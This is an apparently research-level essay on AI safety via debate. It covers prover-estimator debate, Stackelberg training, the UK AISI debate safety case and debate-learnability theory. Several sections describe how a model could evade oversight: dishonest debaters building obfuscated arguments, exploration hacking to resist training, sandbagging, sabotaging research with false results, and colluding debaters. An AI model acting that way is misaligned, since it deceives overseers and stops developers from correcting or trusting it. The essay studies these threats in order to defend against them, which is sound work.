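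Suppose the buyer and seller adapt by replicator dynamics, with the buyer initially lying half the time and accepting half the time, and the seller initially challenging half of all low announcements. Challenges lose money at first, so the seller quickly gives them up. The buyer's probability of accepting rises only to about 53% before the challenges stop, and she ends up always lying. She learns more slowly than the seller because accepting gains her only 1, and only when she has lied and been challenged, while the seller loses much more from a challenge.

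### Small errors and laboratory tests

The mechanism is fragile even among fully rational players if they are slightly uncertain of the value. Suppose the buyer and the seller each receive a separate reading that is wrong with a tiny probability, and a value of 10 is somewhat more likely beforehand. If the buyer always reports her reading truthfully, a seller with a high reading who hears "10" concludes that one of the readings is wrong. The two readings cancel out, so 10 is again the more likely value. The seller expects the buyer to reason the same way after a challenge and refuse the offer, so he doesn't challenge. But then a buyer with a high reading can announce 10 and save 4. Truthful reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, however rare the errors are.

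The 2012 paper proves more generally that if any sequential mechanism implements a rule that violates Maskin monotonicity, arbitrarily small errors of this kind can introduce an undesirable equilibrium. This casts doubt on exactly the additional rules that subgame perfection was supposed to make implementable. Cabrales and Serrano's result about better-response learners also rules out most of them, although it relies on gradual learning instead of uncertainty about the state.

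Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening found further problems in laboratory experiments, reported in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021). Buyers and sellers traded under a mechanism with large fines for lying and for unjustified challenges. Buyers who had lied often retaliated against a justified challenge by refusing the offer, even though accepting would have earned them more. Sellers became reluctant to challenge, which weakened the buyers' incentive to tell the truth. In the numerical example above, the seller would stop challenging if just over a fifth of buyers retaliated.

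Aghion, Fehr, Holden and Wilkening published a related experiment in 2018 that compared trading when both traders knew the value exactly with trading when they were slightly uncertain about it. Many buyers lied even without uncertainty, because they doubted that the seller would respond rationally and expected to earn more by lying. Lying was more common and lasted longer under slight uncertainty.

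Debaters trained only to win have no obvious reason to retaliate, although they might retain some tendency to do so from imitating human writing. The replicator example shows that challenges can be deterred without such a reason, because an untrained response to a challenge deters them as effectively as a spiteful one.

Researchers have tried two kinds of repair. Fehr and colleagues added a concern for reciprocity to the theory and used it to design a mechanism that leaves less room for harmful retaliation. This mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling. *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023), by Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden and colleagues, instead proposes mechanisms in which both parties report at the same time, with a second stage if they disagree. Neither party hears the other's report before making its own, so neither can use it to revise its beliefs about the value. The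 paper proves that such mechanisms are robust to small uncertainty about the state, and in an experiment they induced truth-telling with and without that uncertainty.

The second repair suits debate because a judge can easily ask both debaters for an answer before either sees the other's. It also produces more useful training data, because both debaters report on every question and training tests each report directly. With a challenge stage, the second debater has nothing to do whenever the first appears to tell the truth. Any second stage that follows a disagreement will still become rare once the debaters learn to agree.

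### Unpractised replies in win-lose debate

Plain win-lose debate avoids some of these difficulties. All its equilibria have the same value, so a bad response to an unused move can't lower either side's chance of winning as long as both sides play equilibrium strategies. The bad response matters only when the opponent makes a mistake.

Suppose one debater can either argue normally and win half the time, or fabricate a quotation. Its opponent can expose the fabrication and win 90% of the time, or ignore it and win 60% of the time. Fabricating lowers the first debater's chance of winning either way, so there are equilibria in which the opponent would always expose a fabrication and others in which it never would. All of them have a value of ½, and they can't be distinguished by testing exploitability.

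Training may improve the opponent's reply to fabrication only slightly. If the first debater starts out fabricating 10% of the time and the opponent starts out exposing 10% of fabrications, replicator dynamics eliminate fabrication while the opponent's exposure rate rises only to about 12%. Against a new debater that always fabricates, this opponent would win about 64% of the time instead of 90%. A judge who relied on these debates would accept a fabricated case more than a third of the time, even though both original debaters reached an exact equilibrium in training.

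A developer can look for this weakness by inserting errors into debates and measuring how often the opponent exploits them, then add the same kinds of debate to training. The errors can come from old checkpoints that still make them or from models trained to fabricate or mislead. The developer should report the opponent's record against inserted errors separately from its exploitability, because improving one need not improve the other.

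## Prover-estimator debate and equilibria in which one debater commits first

Practice with inserted errors helps a debater only if it can find them. Some errors would take more computing to find than either debater has, so a dishonest debater can make arguments that contain them without being caught, however well its opponent has trained. *Prover-estimator debate* is a protocol designed for this problem. Its truthful equilibria are Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other replies as well as it can. The inclusion test therefore depends on whether training reaches such an equilibrium, and how closely.

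### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. The researchers changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers, but found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite, although nobody has published its factors. An honest debater can show that it has smaller prime factors by running a primality test and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which unless they can factor the number. In the debate about counting primes,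 Bob could always identify a wrong half-count because he knew the right one. Here the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Dishonest debaters can build such arguments for ordinary questions too. They choose a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have an even chance of being true if their answer were wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then repeat the process. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten independent claims this way, at least one is false 99.9% of the time, yet each sounds like something an honest debater would say. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

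A judge who trusts long arguments rewards obfuscation, but one who distrusts them all rejects some true answers. Irving and colleagues' theorem avoids this dilemma by assuming optimal play, which may require more computation than any debater has. The equilibrium among strategies that real debaters can carry out may be dishonest, in which case training that reached it exactly would produce false answers.

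### The protocol, round by round

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol, developed with Georgios Piliouras, in which the second debater can express uncertainty instead of having to point to a flaw. A July 2026 revision of the theory, which added Chen, Li and Xun as authors, changed how the rewards grow. The steps below follow the revision. In them, d is the number of times the prover breaks a claim down, and ρ is the factor by which the stakes rise each time.

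1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states the probability p that the answer is yes, and a random draw picks "yes" with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The prover says whether p is too low, about right or too high. It then breaks the claim into q subclaims, with a rule for deriving the claim from them.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities, put through the rule, makes the claim true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus p, and if it said "too high", it earns p minus the result. The first of these rewards is multiplied by 1/ρᵈ.
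4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new p. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with stakes ρ times higher.
5. After d breakdowns, a human judge decides the remaining claim directly. The prover again earns the difference between the verdict and p if it named the right direction, and loses that amount if it named the wrong one. The stakes are now 1.

The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Steps 2 and 3 check for consistency. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a different probability for the main claim than the one it gave, it loses reward to a prover that detects the mismatch.

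Suppose ρ = 2, there is one breakdown, and the true answer is yes. An honest prover facing an honest estimator earns 0.25. If the estimator says 60% instead of 100%, the prover's expected first reward falls to 0.15. If the estimator is then honest about the subclaims, the consistency check gives the prover half of 0.4, or 0.2. The estimator can instead stay consistent by misstating its probabilities for the subclaims. If the breakdown never more than doubles errors, at least one of these probabilities must be off by 0.2 or more, and the prover gains at least 0.2 when the judge rules on that subclaim. Either way, the prover ends with at least 0.35, so the estimator loses at least 0.1 by lying.

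The estimator can also handle an obfuscated argument. Suppose a false claim rests on four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and neither debater knows which one is false. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false, with each equally likely, so it gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 75%. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 75% is too low, it has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 and a 25% chance of losing 0.75, so its average gain is zero.

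### The corrected definition of stability

The protocol works only if small errors about the subclaims cause limited errors about the main claim, a property called *stability*. Under the original definition, if the estimator's probability for each subclaim, *given the answers drawn for the earlier ones*, was off by at most ε, the error in the main claim had to be less than ρε, with ρ below 1. Suppose the majority of three subclaims decides the main claim, all three are true, and the estimator independently gives each a 10% chance of being false. The error then shrinks from 10% for each subclaim to 2.8% for the main claim.

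But a dishonest estimator can correlate its errors. It can assign a 15% probability to two of the three subclaims being false, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim still has only a 10% chance of being false, but the chance that a majority are false rises to 15%. The original definition excluded this strategy because, once one subclaim has come up false, the estimator's probabilities for the others are far from the truth. However, the prover can seldom exploit those errors, since the random draw rarely makes the first subclaim false.

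The revised definition limits only the error in each subclaim's overall probability and allows any correlation between subclaims. Under this definition, ρ is 1.5 for a majority of three. If the claim depends on the subclaims at all, ρ can't be below 1, because the estimator can make enough of them false together. Errors therefore don't shrink as they pass from the subclaims to the claim, and the stakes have to rise by a factor of ρ to compensate.

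For an argument whose q steps must all be right, ρ equals q, since the estimator can make a different step false each time. The honest prover's reward is then 1/q^(d+1), no better than the signal from checking random steps. The protocol improves on random checking only when the evidence is redundant, so that one wrong subclaim doesn't overturn the conclusion. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the formal work but argued that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The correction strengthens her case, because it makes explicit how much fragile arguments reduce the honest prover's reward.

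### What the theorem guarantees

Let g = 1/ρ^(d+1) be what an honest prover earns from an honest estimator. Both parts of the theorem concern questions drawn from a fixed distribution.

- *Completeness*: if the prover can answer all the subclaims it needs and its breakdowns are stable, an honest strategy earns at least g on average, whatever the estimator does. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of questions, this holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.
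- *Soundness*: for every prover strategy, some estimator strategy holds the prover's average payoff below g times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small amount η. The estimator needs more computing than the prover, by a bounded amount that grows as η shrinks.

A corollary turns this into a statement about equilibrium. Suppose the prover's policy is within α of the best one to commit to, and the estimator's policy is within α of the best reply. If an honest prover could secure at least (1 − 2ε)g, the actual payoff is at least (1 − 2ε)g − α. If the prover is wrong on a share w of questions, soundness limits its payoff to (1 − w)g + η + α. Combining the two gives

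w ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)/g.

Setting η = εg and requiring α < εg makes w less than 5ε, so the prover is right with probability above 1 − 5ε in every prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium that is accurate enough. Full implementation requires a guarantee for all such equilibria, not just one.

The prover has to commit first because the soundness proof takes a fixed prover and constructs an estimator to suit it, correcting the estimator's probabilities until that prover can detect no more errors. This gives a good estimator for each prover, but not a single estimator that works against all of them. In the example with four subclaims, a prover that happened to know which one was false could pick it every time and gain 0.75. An estimator that adapts to that prover can learn from the prover's choices which subclaim is false, but an estimator that had to commit first could not.

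The leader here is the debater who commits to a whole policy first, not necessarily the one who speaks first in a debate. Because the game is zero-sum, any Nash equilibrium is also a prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, so the corollary would cover it. But the game may have no Nash equilibrium when the debaters have limited computing power, as in the earlier game of choosing numbers to be close together or far apart.

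### How accurate training must be

The tolerance α has to be below ε/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, five breakdowns and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012, although rewards in the final round can be as large as 1. Even a tolerance this small guarantees only that more than 75% of answers are right. If α reaches 0.00012, half of the honest reward, the bound no longer excludes a prover that is always wrong.

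The last column of the table shows how many debates a developer would need to run with each of two strategies to detect, at two standard errors, a payoff difference equal to the tolerance. These counts are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.3 for a debate's total reward. The final round alone contributes that much when the estimator gives a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time.

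| ρ | Breakdowns | Honest reward g | Tolerance for ε = 0.05 | Debates per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.088 | 0.0044 | 37,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.016 | 0.00078 | 1.2 million |
| 4 | 5 | 0.00024 | 0.000012 | 4.8 billion |
| 4 | 10 | 0.00000024 | 0.000000012 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

Gradient training faces the same limit, because the average update towards the better strategy shrinks with the payoff difference while the noise stays the same. Multiplying every reward by 4,096 would scale the average update and the noise equally. A developer can remove part of the noise by averaging over the estimator's stated probabilities instead of sampling from them, which takes only 16 combinations for four subclaims. But this doesn't remove the noise in the final round, where the stakes are highest, because that noise comes from the judge's verdicts and the prover's choice of subclaim.

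Small mistakes by the estimator can also distort the prover's incentives. Suppose the estimator assigns 99.9% probability to subclaims that are certainly true. A prover that picks one and says "too low" gains 0.001 in the final round, about four times the whole reward for honesty. A dishonest prover can do this equally well, since most steps in an obfuscated argument are true. Until the estimator is much better calibrated, the prover gains more by learning where the estimator makes mistakes than by learning to answer correctly.

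Redundant evidence and shallow debates make the requirements far more realistic. With ρ = 1.5, a large training run could meet the tolerance. The result is therefore most promising for questions that independent pieces of evidence can settle, and least promising for long proofs in which every step matters.

### Training a leader and a follower

The protocol's designers conclude that developers can use standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games. They recommend several estimator updates for each prover update, so that the prover always trains against an estimator close to its best reply. At the extreme, an *inner loop* trains the estimator to convergence after every prover step. A *two-timescale* method instead updates both sides continuously but gives the estimator a much higher learning rate.

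A small game shows why the debaters' relative learning speeds matter. The prover chooses x to increase x² + 2xy + y²/2, and the estimator chooses y to decrease it. The estimator's best reply is y = −2x, which gives the prover −x², so a prover that commits first should choose x = 0. With small gradient steps, the players spiral away from x = y = 0 if they learn at equal rates, but converge to it if the estimator learns more than twice as fast as the prover. This point is an equilibrium when the prover commits first, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the prover would gain by changing x if y stayed at 0.

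The general results have the same form. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader's step size becomes negligible relative to the follower's, so the leader barely moves while the follower adapts. The stable end points are local optima for the leader, accounting for how the follower responds. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that a finite ratio of learning rates is enough, as in the example. But the required ratio depends on the curvature of the payoff, which developers of debaters don't know, and the guarantee again covers only local equilibria.

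Other guarantees allow the leader's problem to have many peaks but restrict the follower's. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) restates the known result that two-timescale updates then reach points where the leader's payoff is flat, whereas updates at equal, fixed rates may not. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a weaker restriction, roughly that the follower's gradient always points towards its best reply and grows with the distance from it. It also drops the term in the leader's gradient that accounts for changes in the follower's reply. In a zero-sum game, this term is zero when the follower is at a smooth best reply, because small changes in the reply then don't affect either payoff. But a flat point may still be a poor strategy for the leader.

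Language-model training doesn't clearly meet these conditions. An estimator's neural network can have many local optima, and both sides train only on sampled rewards. Sharing weights is also a problem, because every extra estimator update then changes the prover too. Kenton and colleagues used a single network for both roles. Separate networks, or at least separate trainable parts, would let the developer keep the prover fixed during those updates.

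*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) proves the theorem closest to what a developer would want. It trains a leader and a follower to find responses on which models of human preferences disagree, and penalises both for drifting from a reference policy. With a table of all possible responses and suitable step sizes, the last iterate converges geometrically to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. For language models, the paper replaces the table with policy gradients, which the theorem does not cover.

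Their formula for the leader's policy also shows how weak the penalty would have to be for the prover to be mostly honest. Suppose honesty earns the prover 1/4,096 more than lying, and the reference model is honest half the time. The prover is then honest only 56% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.001, and 92% of the time with a weight of 0.0001. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, but at the usual strengths it would outweigh the incentive for honesty.

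*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that two-timescale training can work in practice on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The follower, which sees the leader's response and tries to write a better one, consistently beat models trained by standard methods. The leader did about as well as a model trained towards a Nash equilibrium. This is good evidence that followers learn useful replies, but such comparisons can't show that payoffs are within 0.000012 of equilibrium.

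### Reading success from the prover's payoff

The designers also suggest that a developer can tell whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, because an honest prover can earn g and a good estimator keeps a dishonest one well below that. Such a test would be useful because it would require no answer key.

The test is more reliable for detecting failure than for confirming success. If the prover earns much less than g, either training has not reached the equilibrium or the questions don't meet the theorem's conditions. Unless the estimator is close to a best reply, a payoff near g doesn't show that the answers are right. Against the estimator that gives 99.9% when it should give 100%, a prover that is always wrong could earn 0.001 and appear to pass easily.

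A developer can partly fix this by training the estimator further against a frozen prover before measuring the payoff, as in a test for exploitability. The prover fails if its payoff then drops well below g. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring their average to within 0.000012 (two standard errors) also takes about 2.4 billion debates.

### The debate safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. They consider an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. They sketch a *safety case*, which is a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a system won't cause unacceptable harm where it is used. Their main example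 is prover-estimator debate, with training continuing during deployment.

Its first main claim is that training has reached an approximate *global* equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. Three subclaims support it.

The first claim, that some efficient pair of models forms such an equilibrium, is meant to be supported by a mathematical proof. The soundness theorem provides part of that proof, but its procedure for constructing the estimator needs the true answer at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size is also very large. With four subclaims per breakdown, five breakdowns, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.05, it exceeds 10¹⁵ operations per bit of the question, ignoring constants. Much smaller estimators may work on ordinary questions, but the theorem does not show that they do.

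The second subclaim is that training has reached a local equilibrium. To test this, Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training and check that the outputs seem reasonable. This is weak evidence, since training can also level off because the rewards are too noisy to guide it.

The third subclaim, that this local equilibrium is approximately global, is the hardest to support. Buhl and colleagues offer as weak evidence that Stackelberg games can be solved in linear time when a table can list every strategy, but they note that debate isn't such a game. They suspect that the debaters' knowledge may be hard to turn into explicit arguments, because knowledge learned from many examples might require a very large tree of claims. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a poor local optimum. They set aside the possibility that a model manipulates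 its own training in more sophisticated ways, because they assume the system is only slightly superhuman.

### Exploration hacking and exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues guess that the main threat to the third subclaim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids some highly rewarded strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. They call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for supporting evidence blank. For example, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. More sampling helps when a debater misses good replies by chance, but a model that deliberately withholds a reply can keep doing so however many samples the developer takes.

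The safety case therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't forgoing substantial reward. Such a guarantee is easier to define than the absence of bad intentions, because it concerns only how much reward the model could have earned. Buhl and colleagues (2025) said they did not know how to obtain robust guarantees and called this a major gap. In prover-estimator debate, even a forgone reward of 0.00012 can be substantial if ρ = 4 and there are five breakdowns.

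One of their proposed checks is to keep training the estimator while the prover stays frozen. If the prover's reward doesn't fall significantly, they take this as evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking. The check can reveal that the estimator was withholding good replies, since further training may find them. On its own, it is weaker evidence about the prover. A prover might always use a strategy that earns 0.2 against any reply while avoiding another strategy that would earn 0.5, and its reward would stay at 0.2 throughout the check.

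The developer should compare the prover's reward with g as well as with its earlier value, because an honest strategy is supposed to earn at least g. The developer should also reverse the roles, freezing the estimator and training the prover, to find out whether the prover could have earned more. Some of the new debaters should start from a different model, because those that start from the same weights as the old ones may withhold the same strategies.

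Another proposal is for the developer to sample many responses from a weaker, trusted model and take the best as an estimate of what the stronger model should have found with more training. Noise can make this estimate misleading. If 100 responses are equally good and each reward has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best will appear about 0.75 better than average by luck, so the developer would have to score it again in new debates. Buhl and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and examining a network's weights for signs that some missing training data would have an unusually large effect.

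Later work supports taking the threat seriously. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively and found that these models could resist reinforcement learning. The paper also found that current frontier models could reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they knew enough about their training. A developer could test the proposed checks in a similar way, by fine-tuning a debater to withhold a known counterargument. If a check doesn't detect the missing reward in that case, it can't be trusted to detect it in a debater that wasn't deliberately trained to withhold arguments.

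## Debaters who must learn what the judge rewards

A debater may also leave out a winning argument because it doesn't know what the judge will accept. Implementation theory excludes this possibility by assuming that the planner announces the mechanism, so the players know what outcome follows from every combination of messages. Trained debaters aren't told the judge's rule and have to infer it from verdicts. The fixed-payoff models of win-lose debate also avoid the problem, because an oracle finds good replies for the debaters.

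In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat this inference as *online learning*, in which a learner answers a stream of questions and gets feedback after each one. They point out that earlier theory explains how a judge could recognise a correct answer when debaters play well, but not how training would teach debaters to find one.

### The protocol and its hidden answers

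Each round has four steps.

1. The environment poses a yes-or-no question.
2. The proposer states an answer, 0 or 1.
3. The proposer and the responder take turns making a fixed number of arguments, with the proposer defending the answer and the responder attacking it.
4. The judge applies a rule to the question and the arguments and announces 0 or 1. The proposer wins if this verdict matches its answer.

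The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one the judge uses. The *true* answer to a question is the one that the proposer can get from the judge whatever the responder argues, and Lechner and colleagues require every rule to give each question exactly one such answer. The judge's rule therefore defines truth, and a debater who knew the rule and could search it fully would know every answer.

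A *mistake* is a round in which the proposer gives a false answer. The debaters never find out which rounds are mistakes, and they can't infer it from the verdict, because a proposer can lose with a true answer by choosing an argument that the responder can refute, and can win with a false answer if the responder misses the refutation. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner sees the right answer after every guess.

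### Why regret limits mistakes

A round is *irrefutable* if the proposer gives the true answer and argues for it so well that no reply could change the verdict. Suppose that of T rounds, U are irrefutable, the proposer loses P, and the responder loses R.

Regret here, unlike external regret, compares a debater with one who knows the judge's rule. A proposer who knew it could have won every round, so the proposer's regret is P. A responder who knew it would still have lost the irrefutable rounds, so the responder's regret is R − U.

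The number of mistakes can't exceed the sum of the two regrets:

- No irrefutable round contains a mistake, so there are at most T − U mistakes.
- Exactly one debater loses each round, so T = P + R.
- There are therefore at most P + (R − U) mistakes.

A developer can count the rounds the proposer loses but not the rounds in which it could not have been refuted, because counting those would require knowing whether the responder had a better reply. If a proposer almost never loses, it may be honest, or the responder may keep missing refutations.

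### Four possible judges

Lechner and colleagues use an example with a single repeated question to show how much the responder matters. Each debater makes one argument, either 0 or 1. The judge's rule depends on the true answer, b, and on which of the proposer's two possible arguments is sound, c. Both b and c can be 0 or 1, so there are four possible rules. The table lists their verdicts.

| Proposer's argument | Responder replies 0 | Responder replies 1 |
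|---|---|---|
| c (sound) | b | b |
| 1 − c (unsound) | 0 | 1 |

A sound argument produces the true verdict whatever the reply, while an unsound one lets the responder choose the verdict.

The proposer picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random and uses it until it loses. It then discards that combination and picks another at random. This strategy loses at most 1.5 rounds on average, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case loss.

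Now suppose the responder also tries to minimise its worst-case loss. In the worst case, the proposer always uses the sound argument and the responder loses all T rounds whatever it does. Every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always repeating the proposer's answer. Against a responder that does this, a proposer that starts with the false answer and the unsound argument wins every round and never changes. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so the debaters make at least T/4 mistakes on average. The proposer can also reach this combination after first losing with the false answer and the sound argument, which raises the average to exactly T/3 + 1/6. In all cases, the proposer loses at most one round.

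A responder that minimises regret replies with the opposite of the proposer's answer. It wins whenever the argument is unsound, so it has no regret. The proposer now loses with every combination except the true answer and the sound argument, and it tries 1.5 losing combinations on average before finding that one. The regret bound therefore limits the expected number of mistakes to 1.5. The exact average is 1, because one of the three losing combinations contains the true answer, so it isn't a mistake.

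The failure occurs because worst-case loss gives the responder no reason to refute. But weak dominance rules out agreeing, because refuting is never worse for the responder and is sometimes better. Nash equilibrium also rules out leaving a false answer unrefuted, since the responder would gain by refuting it.

Gradient training raises a debater's average reward against its current opponent, rather than minimising its worst-case loss. This does favour refuting. If the responder refuted the false answer only 10% of the time, it would get its first win after ten rounds on average, and that win would make refutation more likely in future. But if it sampled the refutation once in 10,000 replies, the first win would take about 10,000 rounds.

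### Opponents who learn less than partners

Minimising regret doesn't always prevent mistakes. In another example from the paper, the debaters face one special question and an unlimited supply of numbered questions. They know the answer to every numbered question is 0, but they don't know the answer to the special question, which the judge announces whatever they argue. On each numbered question, one of the proposer's two arguments is sound, and which one varies unpredictably. If the proposer makes the unsound one, the responder chooses the verdict.

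Cooperating debaters answer 0 to every numbered question and learn the special answer from its first verdict, so they make at most one mistake.

With opposed debaters, a responder that refutes whenever it can has no regret. The proposer can only guess which argument is sound for each new number, so its worst-case regret is T/2 whatever it does. A proposer that ignores past verdicts and guesses the special answer afresh each time has the same worst-case regret, so it counts as optimal even though it is wrong half the time if every question is the special one.

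The example is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it may appear. A proposer that remembered the special answer would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake, so the poor result comes from a standard that rates the two proposers equally. Average rewards distinguish them. On the special question, the true answer always wins and the false one never does. On a numbered question, against a responder that always refutes, the true answer wins half the time and the false one never wins. Opposed debaters trained on these rewards would have a clear incentive to be honest on both kinds of question.

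### The learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues define a *debate learning dimension*, d, for cooperating debaters. It is the largest number of mistakes that the environment can force on debaters who don't randomise, by choosing the least helpful questions and verdicts that still fit at least one possible rule. They prove that d is the best mistake bound such debaters can achieve.

To achieve it, the debaters track every rule that fits the verdicts so far and count how many of their past answers would have been wrong if that rule were the real one. They then choose the answer and arguments that minimize the largest possible total of past and future mistakes.

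Suppose, for example, that there is one question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is 0 and the judge always announces 0, or the answer is 1 and the judge announces 1 only when a debater uses a particular secret argument. The two debaters can test two arguments per round, so they need 2d rounds to test them all. If they alternate between answering 0 and 1 during those rounds, they make at most d mistakes.

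If d is finite, the debaters eventually stop making mistakes, which is a stronger guarantee than good average performance. But no developer could list every rule a human judge might follow, and the paper gives no way to estimate d for a real judge.

### Faulty verdicts

If the judge sometimes departs from the rule, a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. Suppose k verdicts can be wrong, and the environment hides the secret argument by returning 0 the first k times a debater uses it. The debaters must now try each argument k + 1 times before ruling it out. Testing them all takes 2d(k + 1) rounds, and alternating answers leads to as many as d(k + 1) mistakes.

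Debaters can't avoid the problem by randomising. In the first kd rounds, they can rule out fewer than 2d of the 4d arguments. If the environment picks the answer by a fair coin toss and the secret argument at random, any answer the debaters give in those rounds has at least a one-quarter chance of being wrong, so they make at least kd/4 mistakes on average. If 1% of verdicts are faulty and d is 20, at least 5% of answers are wrong. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees an answer after every guess, and k faulty answers add only about k mistakes in the long run, so the error rate would approach 1%.

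Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy whose expected number of mistakes is at most 16kd, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The debaters run 4k copies of the best learner for a reliable judge and give the majority's answer. They take their arguments from one copy, chosen at random, and pass the verdict only to that copy, so the k faulty verdicts reach at most k copies. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have received no faulty verdict. The chosen copy is one of these with probability at least one quarter. A copy that has received no faulty verdict can be wrong at most d times when chosen, which gives at most 4kd such mistakes across all copies. The expected number of majority mistakes is at most four times that, or 16kd. With 1,000 faulty verdicts, the strategy would need 4,000 learners, which is impractical for language models.

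The effect also depends on whether the errors favour one answer. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Another of Lechner and colleagues' examples supports this distinction. Every question has the same unknown answer, and the judge announces it for three of the four combinations of arguments. The exception varies unpredictably from question to question. Debaters who argue at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if a random third of verdicts always favour the false answer, the true answer appears in only half of them (2/3 × 3/4), so the verdicts contain no information and half of the debaters' answers are wrong. If that third were coin flips instead, the true answer would appear two thirds of the time and the debaters could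 still learn it.

Real judges are likely to make the harmful kind of error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates AI agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Irving and colleagues also propose that a model trained to predict human verdicts should judge most debates, which adds the model's errors to people's. They suggest measuring these added errors by showing the same debates to both the model and people.

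UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* analyses debate with a faulty judge at equilibrium instead of during learning. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may overrule the judge on a small share ε of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. This protects against errors even when the developer doesn't know where they are, but only if the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of the relevant questions. UK AISI cautions that trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions, so a judge who errs on 1% of ordinary questions could err on most of those that come up in debates.

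The regret bound, the mistake bound d and the 16kd bound hold for any set of rules, but they only cap the number of mistakes. The examples where learning goes badly, including the one behind the kd/4 lower bound, use sets of rules that Lechner and colleagues constructed to make a point, so they don't show how often real judges would cause such failures. Gradient-trained debaters don't keep a list of possible rules, but pretraining gives them some idea of what judges find convincing, which could make them learn much faster than the bounds suggest or mislead them about an unusual judge. The verdicts in the model are also binary, whereas the fraction of eight votes that Kenton and colleagues used as a reward gives a debater more information about each argument.

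### Would cooperation become collusion?

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate may be promising and neglected. With the four possible judges, partners could make the same argument twice and reply to it differently each time. If the verdict stays the same, the argument is sound and the verdict is the true answer. If the verdict changes, the other argument is sound, and using it once gives the true answer. A responder playing only to win would have no reason to try a reply it expected to fail.

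But these partners share the goal of making few mistakes. Nobody sees the mistakes, so a developer can reward only what is visible, such as the verdict. Suppose both debaters earn 1 whenever the verdict matches the proposer's answer. They then earn the maximum reward in every round if the proposer defends a false answer with an unsound argument and the responder agrees, and refuting the answer would lower both their rewards. Opposed rewards are meant to prevent this collusion, which Lechner and colleagues do not discuss.

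Debaters with opposed rewards gain nothing from such an arrangement. Irving and colleagues note that this holds even if the debaters remember earlier debates, so they also gain nothing by trading favours across debates. The exploration guarantees that Buhl and colleagues call for also depend on opposed rewards, because a responder then loses reward by withholding a refutation. If both debaters were rewarded for agreeing, the responder could withhold a refutation without losing reward, so training it further against a frozen proposer would not reveal the problem.

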